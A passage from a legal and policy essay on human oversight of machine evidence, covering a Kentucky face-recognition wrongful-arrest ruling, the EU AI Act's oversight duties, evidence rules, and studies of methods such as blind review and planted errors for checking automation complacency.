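In November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, took a stricter view in *Osorio v. Kilmer*. The case was at an early stage, so Meredith had to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations were true. The detective, Ryan Kilmer, denies wrongdoing, and neither side has yet had to prove its account.

Diario Judicial, a Spanish-language legal news service, sets out the allegations. On 30 August 2024, a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller thought his Texas driving licence was fake and refused, and he left. The bank's cameras recorded his face clearly.

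Some weeks later, Kilmer confirmed that the licence was fake and ran a still from the footage through face recognition software. The software returned a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a picture from a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer concluded, for reasons that remain unknown, that the profile was Osorio's. Osorio and the man at the bank were both Black men with facial hair, but they had different head shapes, haircuts, features and complexions.

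Kilmer wrote in a criminal complaint that he had found the mugshot using investigative tools, and that the man in it matched the man on the video. He did not mention face recognition. A court issued a warrant, and police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025. Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, spent 15 days in custody and was extradited to Kentucky before he got bail. In March, a grand jury (a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring serious charges) indicted him. Prosecutors dropped the case for good in May, after Osorio showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man on the video presented the cheque.

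A warrant that looks valid normally protects an officer from a claim of unlawful arrest. Osorio therefore had to allege that Kilmer had misled the court knowingly or recklessly, and that the rest of the complaint could not have supported the warrant. Meredith found that Osorio had alleged both. Apart from the supposed photo match, the complaint described a crime without connecting Osorio to it. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Meredith saw "good reason" to think the court would have refused the warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. The same reasoning supported a claim for malicious prosecution, because an officer who supports a charge with deliberate or reckless falsehoods shares responsibility for it.

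Kilmer relied on *Snyder v. United States*, in which an appeals court ruled that an officer's failure to verify information does not by itself make an arrest unlawful. Meredith distinguished *Snyder* because nobody in that case had claimed that the officer misled a judge, and because the information had come from an FBI file, which Meredith considered materially different from an AI's conclusion. The first reason is stronger, because information from the FBI can also be wrong, as it was about Brandon Mayfield.

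Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from personal liability unless they violated a clearly established right. He argued that no earlier case had declared it unconstitutional to rely exclusively on face recognition. Meredith replied that earlier rulings already barred officers from basing probable cause on unreliable evidence and from obtaining arrests with reckless falsehoods. He added that some violations are obvious even without a precedent, and gave the example of a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, whether each passer-by has robbed a bank. When the answer is yes, the detective applies for a warrant and cites "investigative tools". Meredith said any reasonable officer would know that this was not enough. He accepted that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but thought that trusting either without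 question was much the same in principle.

The comparison describes the detective's conduct more accurately than it describes the evidence. A random answer gives no information about who committed a crime, whereas a face match can make one person far more likely than the rest of the population to have done it. But a detective who never checks is complacent whether the source is good or bad, and Kilmer allegedly had an obvious reason to check, because the two men did not look alike.

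The ruling doesn't settle how much a detective must add to an AI's conclusion before making an arrest. Meredith held that the Fourth Amendment, which requires probable cause for an arrest, forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also objected that Kilmer had exercised no independent judgement. If independent judgement is enough, a detective could comply by studying the two photos and finding them alike, which fails the strike-out test. If the rule requires corroboration, he needs evidence like the fingerprint on the box. Meredith did not have to choose, because on the alleged facts Kilmer had done neither. Kilmer could still obtain immunity later if the evidence shows that he did more.

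### Hidden matches and disclosed ones

Much of Osorio's case depends on what Kilmer left out. When an officer has misled a judge, American courts remove the false statements from the warrant application and ask whether the rest shows probable cause. This resembles the strike-out test but removes less, because a true statement stays in even if its only source is a machine. If Kilmer had written that software had returned Osorio's mugshot and that he had looked no further, a court would have had no false statement to remove, and the outcome would have depended on whether the judge considered the disclosed match sufficient. In Dillon's case, the judge signed a warrant whose application disclosed a 93 per cent match.

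In a Cleveland homicide case, a detective who had used Clearview AI's software applied for a search warrant without explaining how he had used it or what its limits were. Kessler argues in *State v. Tolbert*, a brief published by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, that the detective presented a lead as a positive identification, and that without this falsehood the application gave no adequate reason to search one particular apartment in a building with several. A trial judge suppressed the evidence from the search, but an appeals court ordered him to reconsider because he had not properly stated his reasons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scrutinize Facial Recognition Tech in Warrant, Ohio Court Orders*.

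Police policies often contain their own sole-basis rule. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) provides that face recognition "does not by itself establish probable cause" for an arrest or a search warrant. Florence's police already had a similar policy when Kilmer ran his search. It did not prevent Osorio's arrest, but it helped him in court because Meredith treated it as notice to the detective that he could not rely on the software alone. A policy that nobody routinely enforces may therefore still matter in a lawsuit. New Jersey's legislators are considering a firmer version, a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

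### The duty to oversee

The AI Act regulates the conditions in which a person makes a decision as well as the decision itself. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Deployers, such as police forces, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

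Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and the Act mentions no other psychological bias. In an earlier opinion, the European Parliament cited experiments in which people gave AI more authority than its designers intended, and warned that a human in the loop is not always a feasible corrective. The final Act omits that explanation.

A detective can comply with a duty to remain aware of automation bias and still be complacent. She can read a warning about it every morning and then approve fifty matches without reading them. The warning may help, but Skitka's warnings to her students reduced only one of the two kinds of error.

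Laux and Ruschemeier mainly question who bears the duty. The provider has to enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer, where motivation and organisation also contribute to it. A software company can redesign a screen but can't reduce a detective's caseload or stop her superiors from rewarding quick arrests. The Act also classifies systems as high-risk without considering whether their design encourages over-reliance.

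Enforcement would be difficult even against the right party. Suppose a detective accepts a false match and a regulator accuses the software company of breaching Article 14. The regulator would have to establish that she relied too much on the match, and that the software's design was at fault rather than her workload or existing suspicions. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that such over-reliance is hard to prove. They propose that harmonised standards, the technical specifications that help companies comply with the Act, should refer to the latest research on automation bias. They also ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself as a risk instead of only requiring awareness of it. A regulator would then assess how often the overseer let errors through instead of what she knew.

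The Act comes closer to requiring a real check in Article 14(5), which covers remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. In the example of a thousand face matches, 20 of them false, one thorough reviewer misses four of the false matches. If a second thorough reviewer worked independently, both would miss only about one. If the two reviewers each opened only 30 per cent of the files, about 12 false matches would get through. The real figures would be worse if both reviewers found the same faces hard to distinguish, or if the second knew the first had approved the match. Two people who compare the same photos also add nothing that survives the strike-out test.

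The duty has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where double verification is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A member state can therefore drop the duty for the police searches in which a mistake may put someone in jail. An exception might make sense for an urgent search for a kidnapped child, but it is harder to justify when a detective has months to investigate a bad cheque.

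These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and those for law enforcement uses now start on 2 December 2027. The delay also covers the sole-basis rule for recorded images. The Article 5 ban on acting solely on a live match is already in force, as is the older police directive. None of the Act's oversight duties would directly govern a car's drowsiness alert, even if the alert later becomes evidence, because the EU regulates cars mainly through vehicle-approval law.

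### What a court may admit

Rules of evidence can keep weak machine output from jurors who might defer to it. American courts test the reliability of human experts, but machine output offered without an expert mostly avoids this test, as Roth observed. Under proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, courts could admit such output only if it met the standards for expert testimony, which require sufficient data and a reliable method, reliably applied to the case. The rule would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments.

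The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and accepted comments until February 2026. Further judicial committees and the Supreme Court must approve it, and Congress then has time to reject it, so it could not take effect before December 2027.

Rule 707 would give the driver in the drowsiness case a useful argument. The prosecutor would have to show that the car's method was reliable and had worked properly on this journey, although the car had not stored most of its measurements. The rule would do little for Osorio or Dillon, because prosecutors dropped both cases before trial. It would also still let a judge accept a validation study without asking whether the test samples resembled the evidence.

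Roth's *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* recommends testing machines before their output reaches a courtroom. American courts already apply special rules to some kinds of human testimony whose errors cross-examination rarely exposes. For example, a judge must hold a reliability hearing if police obtained an eyewitness identification under unnecessarily suggestive conditions. Roth would require independent stress tests of forensic software and would sometimes exclude algorithms that nobody had validated in relevant circumstances. Courts have admitted results from Google Earth as evidence of guilt without such scrutiny, although scientists have measured the program's errors. A trusted intermediary could do the testing in private to protect trade secrets. Testing requirements do not depend on a juror's attention, so complacency is less likely to defeat them.

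The law could also require corroboration. Roth notes that American law already does so for some confessions and for accomplice testimony. A similar rule for machines could require a second system, such as another DNA program. Even a complacent analyst would notice if one program favoured the prosecution and the other the defence. But somebody would have to define agreement, because if it only meant favouring the same side, STRmix and TrueAllele would count as confirming each other in the drug case that Thompson studied, although their likelihood ratios were far apart.

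The second system must also be prone to different errors from the first. Two face recognition programs may choose the same lookalike because both search for resemblance. A blood test would corroborate a breath test better than a second device of the same model would. If the law required two systems, manufacturers would also have a reason to make them agree, much as the Alcotest's software moved its fuel-cell reading towards the infrared one.

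A further rule would exclude machine output on the ultimate question, which the fact-finder has to decide. In federal criminal trials, experts may not state an opinion on whether the defendant had the mental state that the offence requires. Silverman and colleagues similarly reserve offence-level questions for the court. Applied to the car, the rule would admit a record that an alert sounded but exclude an output classing the driver as negligent.

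A rule that requires a human decision leaves room for judgement, but it can't make anyone exercise it. If jurors hear "driver drowsy" and have no other account of the journey, they can easily conclude that the driver was unfit to drive. A per se offence such as Maria's leaves even less room for judgement, because the verdict depends almost entirely on the number.

### A person who must answer for the output

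Courts can also refuse an output unless somebody takes responsibility for it. In autumn 2026, a court in Maricopa County, Arizona, released a drink-driving suspect because software had helped to write the arrest report. According to ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*, the report ended with a notice stating that the content reflected the officer's own observations and recollections. Commissioner Daniel Fenzel could not tell how much of the account the software had written, because the officer's original version was not attached. He ruled that he was "unable to determine probable cause at this time".

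An officer can give the kind of assurance in the notice without reading the report. Fenzel's ruling gives police a reason to keep and submit the original account, which a reader can compare with the final version. The ruling also had a drawback. The trooper reported that the car was travelling at more than 100 miles an hour and that its driver smelled of alcohol. He could have sworn to both from memory, so a short statement in his own words might have been enough. Prosecutors did later charge the driver.

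The simplest way to make someone answer for machine evidence at trial is to require an expert to vouch for the machine. In the United States, calling an expert would also bring the output under the reliability tests that Roth describes. But the expert might know only how to operate the machine. A DNA analyst can testify that she entered the data correctly and that her laboratory validated the software, but be unable to explain why the ratio was 1.2 million and not 1,000. Jurors may then believe the result because she is confident in it, even though she has no way to check it.

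Coleman (2026), in *Human Confrontation*, bases the requirement on the Constitution's Confrontation Clause, which entitles criminal defendants to confront the witnesses against them. Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the clause has covered only "testimonial" statements, roughly those made to serve as evidence at a trial. The Supreme Court has held that a human analyst's forensic report can be testimonial but has implied that a device's printout might not be. A laboratory could therefore avoid confrontation by replacing its analysts with machines. Coleman argues that when the state does this, the machine's output should count as testimonial, and courts should exclude it unless the prosecution produces a human witness.

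Coleman calls this person a "proximate witness", someone closely connected to the system who testifies on its behalf. Courts would consider the person's involvement, knowledge, representativeness and responsibility. They could also consider other criteria, and more than one person may have to testify. Suppose robots collect DNA at a murder scene and an automated laboratory reports a match. Someone who helped to design the robots and is responsible for maintaining and operating them might be an adequate witness for what they report. The laboratory's report might be inadmissible unless a person had checked it.

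Coleman's main reason is dignity. Even perfectly reliable machines could not acknowledge the defendant or give her a part in the proceedings, so handing over the source code would not be enough. Coleman cites other scholars who disagree. Clark suggests that defining what algorithms do as testimony would be a mistake, and Welton considers alternatives that include disclosing the code and letting defendants experiment with the machine.

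The Alcotest litigation supports using both code review and the programmer's testimony, since the code revealed the memory error and the testimony revealed the fuel-cell adjustment. Coleman's "human-plus" approach allows for this by requiring the prosecution to produce both a person and the machine.

A requirement to supply a witness could itself produce complacency. A laboratory might pay someone to sign a thousand automated reports so that she can appear in court, and she could score well on involvement and responsibility without having examined the result. But a lawyer can cross-examine her, unlike the machine, and ask how long she spent on the report, what would have made her reject it, and when she last rejected one. If she can't answer, jurors will at least know that nobody checked the result.

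Most defendants would never get to ask, because they plead guilty. Coleman also mentions ways to reduce the burden on the state, such as notice-and-demand laws. Under these laws, the prosecution announces that it will use a report and calls the witness only if the defendant insists. This saves time in undisputed cases, but a defendant with an inattentive lawyer may lose the right without noticing. The drowsiness alert would probably fall outside the rule, because it was meant to make the driver take a break, not to accuse him at trial.

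### The case against requiring a human

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, criticises the whole approach. He surveyed 41 policies and found that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies create a false sense of security that legitimises tools governments should not have adopted, and that they let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the tools' defects.

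The face recognition arrests give this argument some support. Police in Florence and Jacksonville Beach had policies that treated a match as a lead, and both forces could cite them as proof of responsible use, but neither policy prevented a wrongful arrest. A police chief will find it easier to buy the software if he can promise that a detective always decides, even if he doesn't know how well detectives decide.

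Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, criticise the assumption that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both, because the combination is a system of its own and can fail in new ways. They distinguish nine roles a human might have, including correcting errors, protecting dignity and taking responsibility. They want lawmakers to specify which role the human has and create the conditions for performing it. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions competence and authority, but a detective with both may still lack the time or the records to catch a false match. Coleman's witness has a better-defined role, which is to be available for the defendant to confront, whether or not the machine was right.

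In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) warns that the human may end up protecting the machine. She compares operators of automated systems to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When a complex system fails, the nearest person, who may have had little control over it, takes the blame, and the technology's reputation survives. A DNA analyst who vouches for software she cannot examine is in this position. If the software's ratio is wrong, the defence will question her competence, though the error may lie in an assumption the developer made years before.

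Kilmer is a poor example of a crumple zone, at least on Osorio's account, because he had the footage, the mugshot and several months, and could have asked where Osorio was on the day. He also chose what to tell the court. Letting him blame the software would give every detective a reason not to check its results. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) examines what it means for police to rely on systems that have no agency. Since nobody can hold the software to account, a person must be responsible for an accusation. But suing one detective does not hold to account those who bought the software and decided how much training he would get.

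Green's objection is strongest against rules that treat a person's presence as the safeguard. It is much weaker against a rule like Detroit's, which a detective cannot satisfy just by being present, or against a requirement to test the software first. Such rules may even reduce the use of a poor tool, because a match that always needs independent evidence is less useful to a busy detective. They do not help when a machine's output is the only possible evidence, as when there is a faint DNA trace and no witnesses. The state must then either trust the output or drop the case.

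Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan. A police force that promised to have detectives check every match would need to know how many false matches the detectives catch, and hardly any force could supply that number today.

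## Ways to make the human check work

Telling people to be careful does little to reduce automation complacency, so researchers have looked for changes in procedure that make a real check more likely. Even a real check can make results worse, because a careful reviewer also rejects some correct outputs.

### Whether people and machines do better together

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with an AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the pair did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a person with an AI would beat a person without one about 65 times in 100, but the pair would lose to the better solo performer about 60 times in 100. *When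 combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier review by the same researchers, found this pattern with mostly older kinds of AI.

Results varied widely between studies, and AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction for the newer review, which may have introduced errors. The review also left out simple predictive models, so its averages may not hold for face recognition or DNA software. Detectives can still use its finding that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this comparison between studies does not establish the cause.

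*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes social workers who probably made better decisions than an algorithm would have made alone. In an American county, groups of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random share of families, the group could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would later remove the child from home. Children in those families had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the number of investigations stayed the same. Grimon and Mills had to estimate how the algorithm would have done alone, because it was not legally or practically possible to let it decide real cases.

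The score summarised a family's past records, and the workers also knew what the caller had just alleged. Notes of their discussions suggest that the score left them more time to consider what had changed in the family. A detective divides the work similarly if she looks for time cards instead of comparing the two photos again.

Eight methods are meant to give the person checking more independence, time or motivation. Much of the evidence comes from studies of volunteers or from other fields, and some of it is about the problem rather than the remedy.

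| Method | Cause of complacency it addresses | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the output | The machine's answer becomes the starting point | Volunteers with mock criminal cases, court forecasts and a nutrition task |
| Hiding context and revealing it in stages | Expectations change what people see | Fingerprint examiners (the problem); volunteers with a mock risk assessment (the remedy) |
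| A blind second reviewer | Each checker relies on the other | Forensic examiners, face-matching volunteers and student pilots (the problem) |
| Written reasons for agreeing too | Objecting takes more work than agreeing | Volunteers checking company figures (the problem) |
| Limits on caseload | Other work crowds out the check | A cockpit simulator and pathologists |
| Confidence scores and explanations | People can't tell when the machine is unreliable | House prices, diabetes and other laboratory tasks |
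| Jury instructions | Jurors don't know how the machine errs | Jurors told to ignore evidence |
| Defence reruns | Officials gain little by finding an error | Real litigation, without controlled tests |

### Judging before seeing the output

A detective can compare the faces and record her opinion before she sees the software's score, so that the machine's answer doesn't become her starting point. She may then change her mind, but the system keeps both entries. Ideally she would see several candidates in random order, because a file with only one face would show her which one the software chose.

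The first experiment in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested this order with 150 Spanish volunteers. Each read three criminal cases with witness statements that pointed clearly towards guilt or innocence. In the last case, the AI contradicted the witnesses. Of the people who judged this case before seeing the AI's answer, 66.2 per cent were right, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who saw the answer first. But after the first group saw the AI's wrong answer, only 43.2 per cent were right in their final decision, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2 per cent. A second experiment with 260 people also found no lasting benefit.

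Few people adopted the AI's error outright. Of the 74 who judged first, ten ended up agreeing with it and 32 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. A medium probability should lead to an innocent defendant's acquittal at trial, but it might be enough for an arrest.

The same paper describes two studies with more encouraging results. In one, people who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish followed wrong advice less often if they answered before seeing it, though they still followed some of it. In the other, people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again. Their forecasts were most accurate when they made one before seeing the algorithm's and another afterwards.

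The method takes extra time, and people may benefit less when the machine is correct. In the Spanish experiment, participants who had seen the AI's correct answers did better on those cases, although the larger experiment found no significant difference. A hurried detective can also defeat the method by entering a token opinion. The method can't help a juror faced with a DNA statistic, because she has no estimate of her own to record.

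Software that responds to a person's first answer may also weaken the method. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports an experiment in which the AI explained why its suggestion was better than the answer the person had just chosen. These participants relied on wrong suggestions about as much as participants who got an ordinary explanation without deciding first. The researchers suspect the tailored explanation was more persuasive. The software should therefore not have access to a detective's first opinion.

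The first entry is worth keeping even if she changes her mind. If she first wrote "different man, no scar" and later wrote "match", a defence lawyer can ask what changed. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* suggests going further and having a third person or a committee examine any disagreement between the human and the AI. That would take the decision away from someone who has just seen a reason to give in to the AI.

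### Hiding context and revealing it in stages

Under linear sequential unmasking, a forensic examiner describes the mark from the crime scene before she sees the suspect's print. *Biased and Biasing* explains that this prevents her from reading details of the print back into the mark, and that the FBI adopted a more linear approach partly because of the Mayfield error. An expanded version also orders the remaining information. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, the examiner should start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A case manager withholds anything irrelevant to the examiner's task, such as a confession.

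Such information influences experts. In one study, fingerprint examiners changed 17 per cent of their own earlier judgements of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) recounts the study.

In their own experiment, Stewart and Kukucka gave 149 volunteers two mock face searches, each with three presumably innocent candidates. In one search, scores of 98, 90 and 84 were randomly assigned to the candidates. Volunteers rated the face with the highest score as most like the culprit's, but were no more likely to identify that man as the culprit than the others. In the other search, randomly assigned biographies replaced the scores. Of the volunteers who picked someone, 51 per cent chose the man described as having committed similar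 crimes, about twice the share who chose either of the others.

Hiding a suspect's record may therefore matter more than hiding the software's score. The comparison is uncertain because one search used white faces and the other used Black faces. Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding both the record and the score, and shuffling the candidates. They recommend showing the scores, if at all, only after the reviewer has recorded a decision.

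Delaying information may not work as well as withholding it. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, asked 308 volunteers to apply a standard risk scale to a fictional man convicted of rape and then decide how closely to follow the result. Irrelevant details about the case made the volunteers depart further from the result, whether they read them before or after using the scale. The data were 6.45 times more probable if the delay had no effect than if it helped.

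Critics replied that sequential unmasking requires examiners never to see irrelevant details. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) answered in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* that a psychologist assessing an offender has to read the whole file, often without clear rules about what is relevant. They also conceded that their volunteers were not experts and that they had tested only one part of the method. Both sides agree that it is best not to have the biasing information. A fingerprint examiner can avoid it because the work requires only the prints, but a prosecutor eventually has to read everything.

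If an examiner knows about a confession and it tips them towards a match, the jury will in effect count the confession twice, because jurors will hear it too. This can happen even if the examiner is right more often for knowing about the confession, since it is evidence of guilt. That gain in accuracy is the usual objection to withholding context. Context can also lower the amount of similarity an examiner requires to declare a match. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a model by Thompson in which lowering that threshold can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

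The main difficulty is staffing, because a case manager has to know the whole case and decide what to pass on. Smaller police units may have nobody to spare, but a detective could still send the photos to a colleague who knows nothing about the suspect.

### A second reviewer who doesn't know the first answer

A blind second reviewer receives the same material without the machine's score or the first reviewer's decision. This is meant to stop the reviewers from relying on each other, as Skitka's paired students may have done. Knowing an earlier decision is a common source of bias. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* reports that fingerprint examiners tended to abandon a correct match when they believed someone had earlier declared the match by mistake. It also cites a review that found evidence of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. These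 results are a good reason to conceal the first reviewer's decision, but they don't measure how many errors a blind reviewer would catch.

Blinding also can't make a close lookalike easier to reject. If two thorough reviewers each miss four of 20 false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only about one. But if five of the 20 are close lookalikes, and all of each reviewer's misses are among those five, about three will get past both. The second reviewer then catches only about one of the four that the first missed. A second person would be more useful checking where the suspect was on the day of the crime.

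A laboratory can also accidentally reveal the first reviewer's conclusion by sending the second reviewer only cases in which the first found a match. To avoid this, it has to include some cases that the first reviewer ruled out as matches, which adds to the cost of doing the work twice. A police unit could save money by using second reviewers only for matches that might lead to an arrest.

### Written reasons and time to find them

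Many systems make disagreement harder than agreement. Catalonia's RisCanvi, for example, estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that a second person must approve any change an official makes to its ratings. Officials disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the prisoners it classified as high-risk went on to reoffend. This doesn't prove that the officials are complacent, since "high risk" may mean only a higher risk than other prisoners. But the need for approval gives officials who are unsure about a rating a reason to leave it unchanged.

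A unit could remove this incentive by requiring written reasons for agreeing as well as for overriding. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people accepted more errors when objecting took extra work, which gives the idea some support. But the experiment did not test whether making agreement just as much work would help.

Written reasons can fail if the detective just enters a stock phrase such as "facial features consistent". The form should require facts the software did not provide, such as whether the suspect has the robber's tattoo and what evidence places him in the city that day. It should also make those facts easy to find. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a model in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and rely less on an AI when checking its answer is easier than doing the task themselves. A form that only adds paperwork could use up the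 time the detective needs for the check.

Caseloads need limits because checks take that time. The cockpit and pathology experiments suggest that other work and time pressure can each make checks worse. Neither experiment gives a safe number of face matches per day, but a unit can estimate one from how long a proper check takes. A reviewer with six hours and 40 files has nine minutes for each, but if each check takes half an hour because she has to phone an employer, she can do only twelve.

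The unit then needs to pay for more reviewers or run fewer searches. It must also decide what happens to the other 28 files. If those matches go forward without review, the limit doesn't protect the people in them, so an unreviewed match should lead to no action. Even a reviewer with enough time may not use it to check, which is a reason to combine the limit with a form on which reviewers record facts.

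### Confidence scores and explanations

*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes remedies that make people consider the evidence for themselves from those that help them understand how reliable the system is. Confidence scores are the second kind. In a study of house-price estimates cited by *First Impressions* (2026), showing the model's confidence helped people adjust their trust to its accuracy. *Engaging with AI* (2025) also found that people relied less on wrong suggestions when they could see the AI's confidence, but that asking them to reflect on their own confidence made little difference.

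An explanation can make people rely on a machine more without making them better at telling when it is wrong. *Engaging with AI* warns that users may trust a visual aid without considering whether the suggestion is right. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over unaided people in studies where the AI gave explanations. But if a person is right whenever she rejects a wrong output, and wrong whenever she rejects a right one, an explanation that makes her accept more of both can raise her overall accuracy while she misses more of the machine's errors.

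| Of 100 outputs, 90 right and 10 wrong | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs she accepts | 63 | 81 |
| Wrong outputs she accepts | 4 | 7 |
| Correct decisions | 69 | 84 |

The explanation makes her more accurate overall because it leads her to accept more of the machine's output, most of which is right. In a police unit, she would also accept three more false matches. Explanations may work better when they make people think for themselves. *First Impressions* cites a diabetes-prediction study in which combining explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

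Showing uncertainty takes little effort if the figure already exists, but a figure that measures the wrong thing can do more harm than no figure. Dillon's 93 per cent, for example, measured resemblance, not the chance that he was the right man.

### Telling jurors how the machine fails

Roth calls jury instructions an underused tool against complacency, because jurors can't allow for a fault they have never heard of. An instruction about a breath test might explain how a badly calibrated device produces a high reading and which records would reveal the bad calibration. The judge could give the instruction just before jurors hear the result, so that they don't form a view and then have to revise it.

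Oberlader and Verschuere cite a meta-analysis of 48 tests with 8,474 participants, which found that inadmissible evidence influenced jurors' verdicts even when they had been told to ignore it. A general warning not to be too impressed by machines is a different kind of instruction, but it may fail in the same way. An instruction about a known fault may work better, because it gives jurors a fact to use, which is easier than forgetting one.

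The instruction could also make jurors too suspicious, so that they doubt sound readings as much as faulty ones. It would then protect some innocent drivers and release some guilty ones without improving anyone's judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* cites a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to distinguish correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A mock-jury test should therefore include both sound and faulty machines, and the instruction should count as a success only if it reduces belief in the faulty machines more than in the sound ones.

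Jury instructions require almost nothing from the court, but a judge can describe a machine's faults only after somebody has found them. Instructions also don't help defendants who plead guilty, because no jury hears their cases.

### Letting the defence rerun the software

The defence has a motive to find errors, whereas a detective who finds one loses her suspect and an examiner who finds one creates extra work for her laboratory. Roth would give the defence the program, the data and the necessary training, so that its expert could change an input and rerun the analysis. She compares this to asking a human expert a hypothetical question. For a DNA mixture, the defence expert might raise the assumed number of contributors from three to four. If the likelihood ratio fell from a million to 50, the jury would learn that the larger figure depended on the laboratory's choice to assume three.

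Defendants don't always get this access. Roth reports that the company behind TrueAllele lets them use the program for a limited time, with restrictions and without the source code. Some training courses are closed to people outside law enforcement, and some academics have in effect been refused licences to study forensic software. Roth also cites the legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin, who would admit computer simulations only if the other side can change the key inputs.

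The best evidence that a second run can be informative is the case in which two DNA programs gave ratios of 24 and more than a million. But one case can't show how often reruns would expose a serious problem. Reruns also require experts, whom poor defendants can't afford unless the state pays. And changing the inputs won't reveal an error in the code that affects every run alike.

The defence's motive is also a weakness, because an expert could try 50 settings and present only the one that helps her client. A prosecutor's laboratory could do the same. Roth would require the side offering a DNA result to disclose every run on the sample. The rule would be fairer if it applied to both sides and each expert wrote down which settings she considers plausible before she starts.

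### Planting known errors

A police unit can't easily tell how well any of these methods works, because nobody knows which matches in its real cases are false. Airport security deals with this problem by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage and recording whether screeners notice them. A police unit could do the same with known false matches.

1. Someone outside the unit prepares files with matches that are known to be false, makes them look like ordinary cases and keeps a private list of them.
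2. Reviewers receive these files among their real work and treat them as usual.
3. As soon as a reviewer records a decision, the system marks the file as a test and removes it. Nobody may request a warrant, arrange a line-up or add a name to a police database because of it.
4. The outside auditor counts how many planted errors the reviewers caught.

If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 67 to 89 per cent. If they catch 12, the rate is 24 per cent, with an interval of about 14 to 37 per cent. These intervals don't overlap, so 50 tests are enough to distinguish good checking from bad. Ten tests are too few, because a reviewer who catches eight errors could have a true rate anywhere from 49 to 94 per cent. Small units would have to pool their results, and could then assess the method but not each person.

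The auditor must also plant matches known to be true and count how many the reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a catch rate of 100 per cent.

A low catch rate may also mean that the task is too hard, not that the reviewer is complacent. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that researchers need a baseline of human decisions made without the AI, and can't infer reliance when a person's first answer already agreed with the AI's. The auditor could therefore give some reviewers the same photos without mentioning the software. If these reviewers catch 70 per cent of the errors and those who see a match catch 24 per cent, the match is probably influencing the second group. If both groups catch 24 per cent, the unit needs better images, better reviewers or evidence other than faces.

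Stewart and Kukucka propose a related test. They would add to the candidate list lookalikes who could not have committed the crime, for instance because they had already died, so that choosing one is certainly a mistake. Without such faces, a candidate list resembles "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer". In their experiment, where every candidate was presumably innocent, 74 per cent of volunteers picked someone in the search with scores.

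Planting errors might also improve the reviewers' work. Stewart and Kukucka note that experience makes people more accurate only if they learn whether they were right, and reviewers can learn within seconds whether they caught a planted error. But reviewers who know about the tests may start looking for signs of a planted file instead of a false match. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, they may also keep reviewers more alert than usual, in which case the measured catch rate will overstate how well reviewers do once the tests stop.

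The planted errors must also resemble the ones that put people in jail. If reviewers can catch every planted error by spotting a difference between two faces, a unit could score well and still have arrested Nick, whose photos really were of him. Some files should contain two faces that look the same and have an employer's record that rules the suspect out, which reviewers see only if they ask for it. These files take longer to prepare because somebody has to play the employer.

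### The drowsiness alert from the roadside to the verdict

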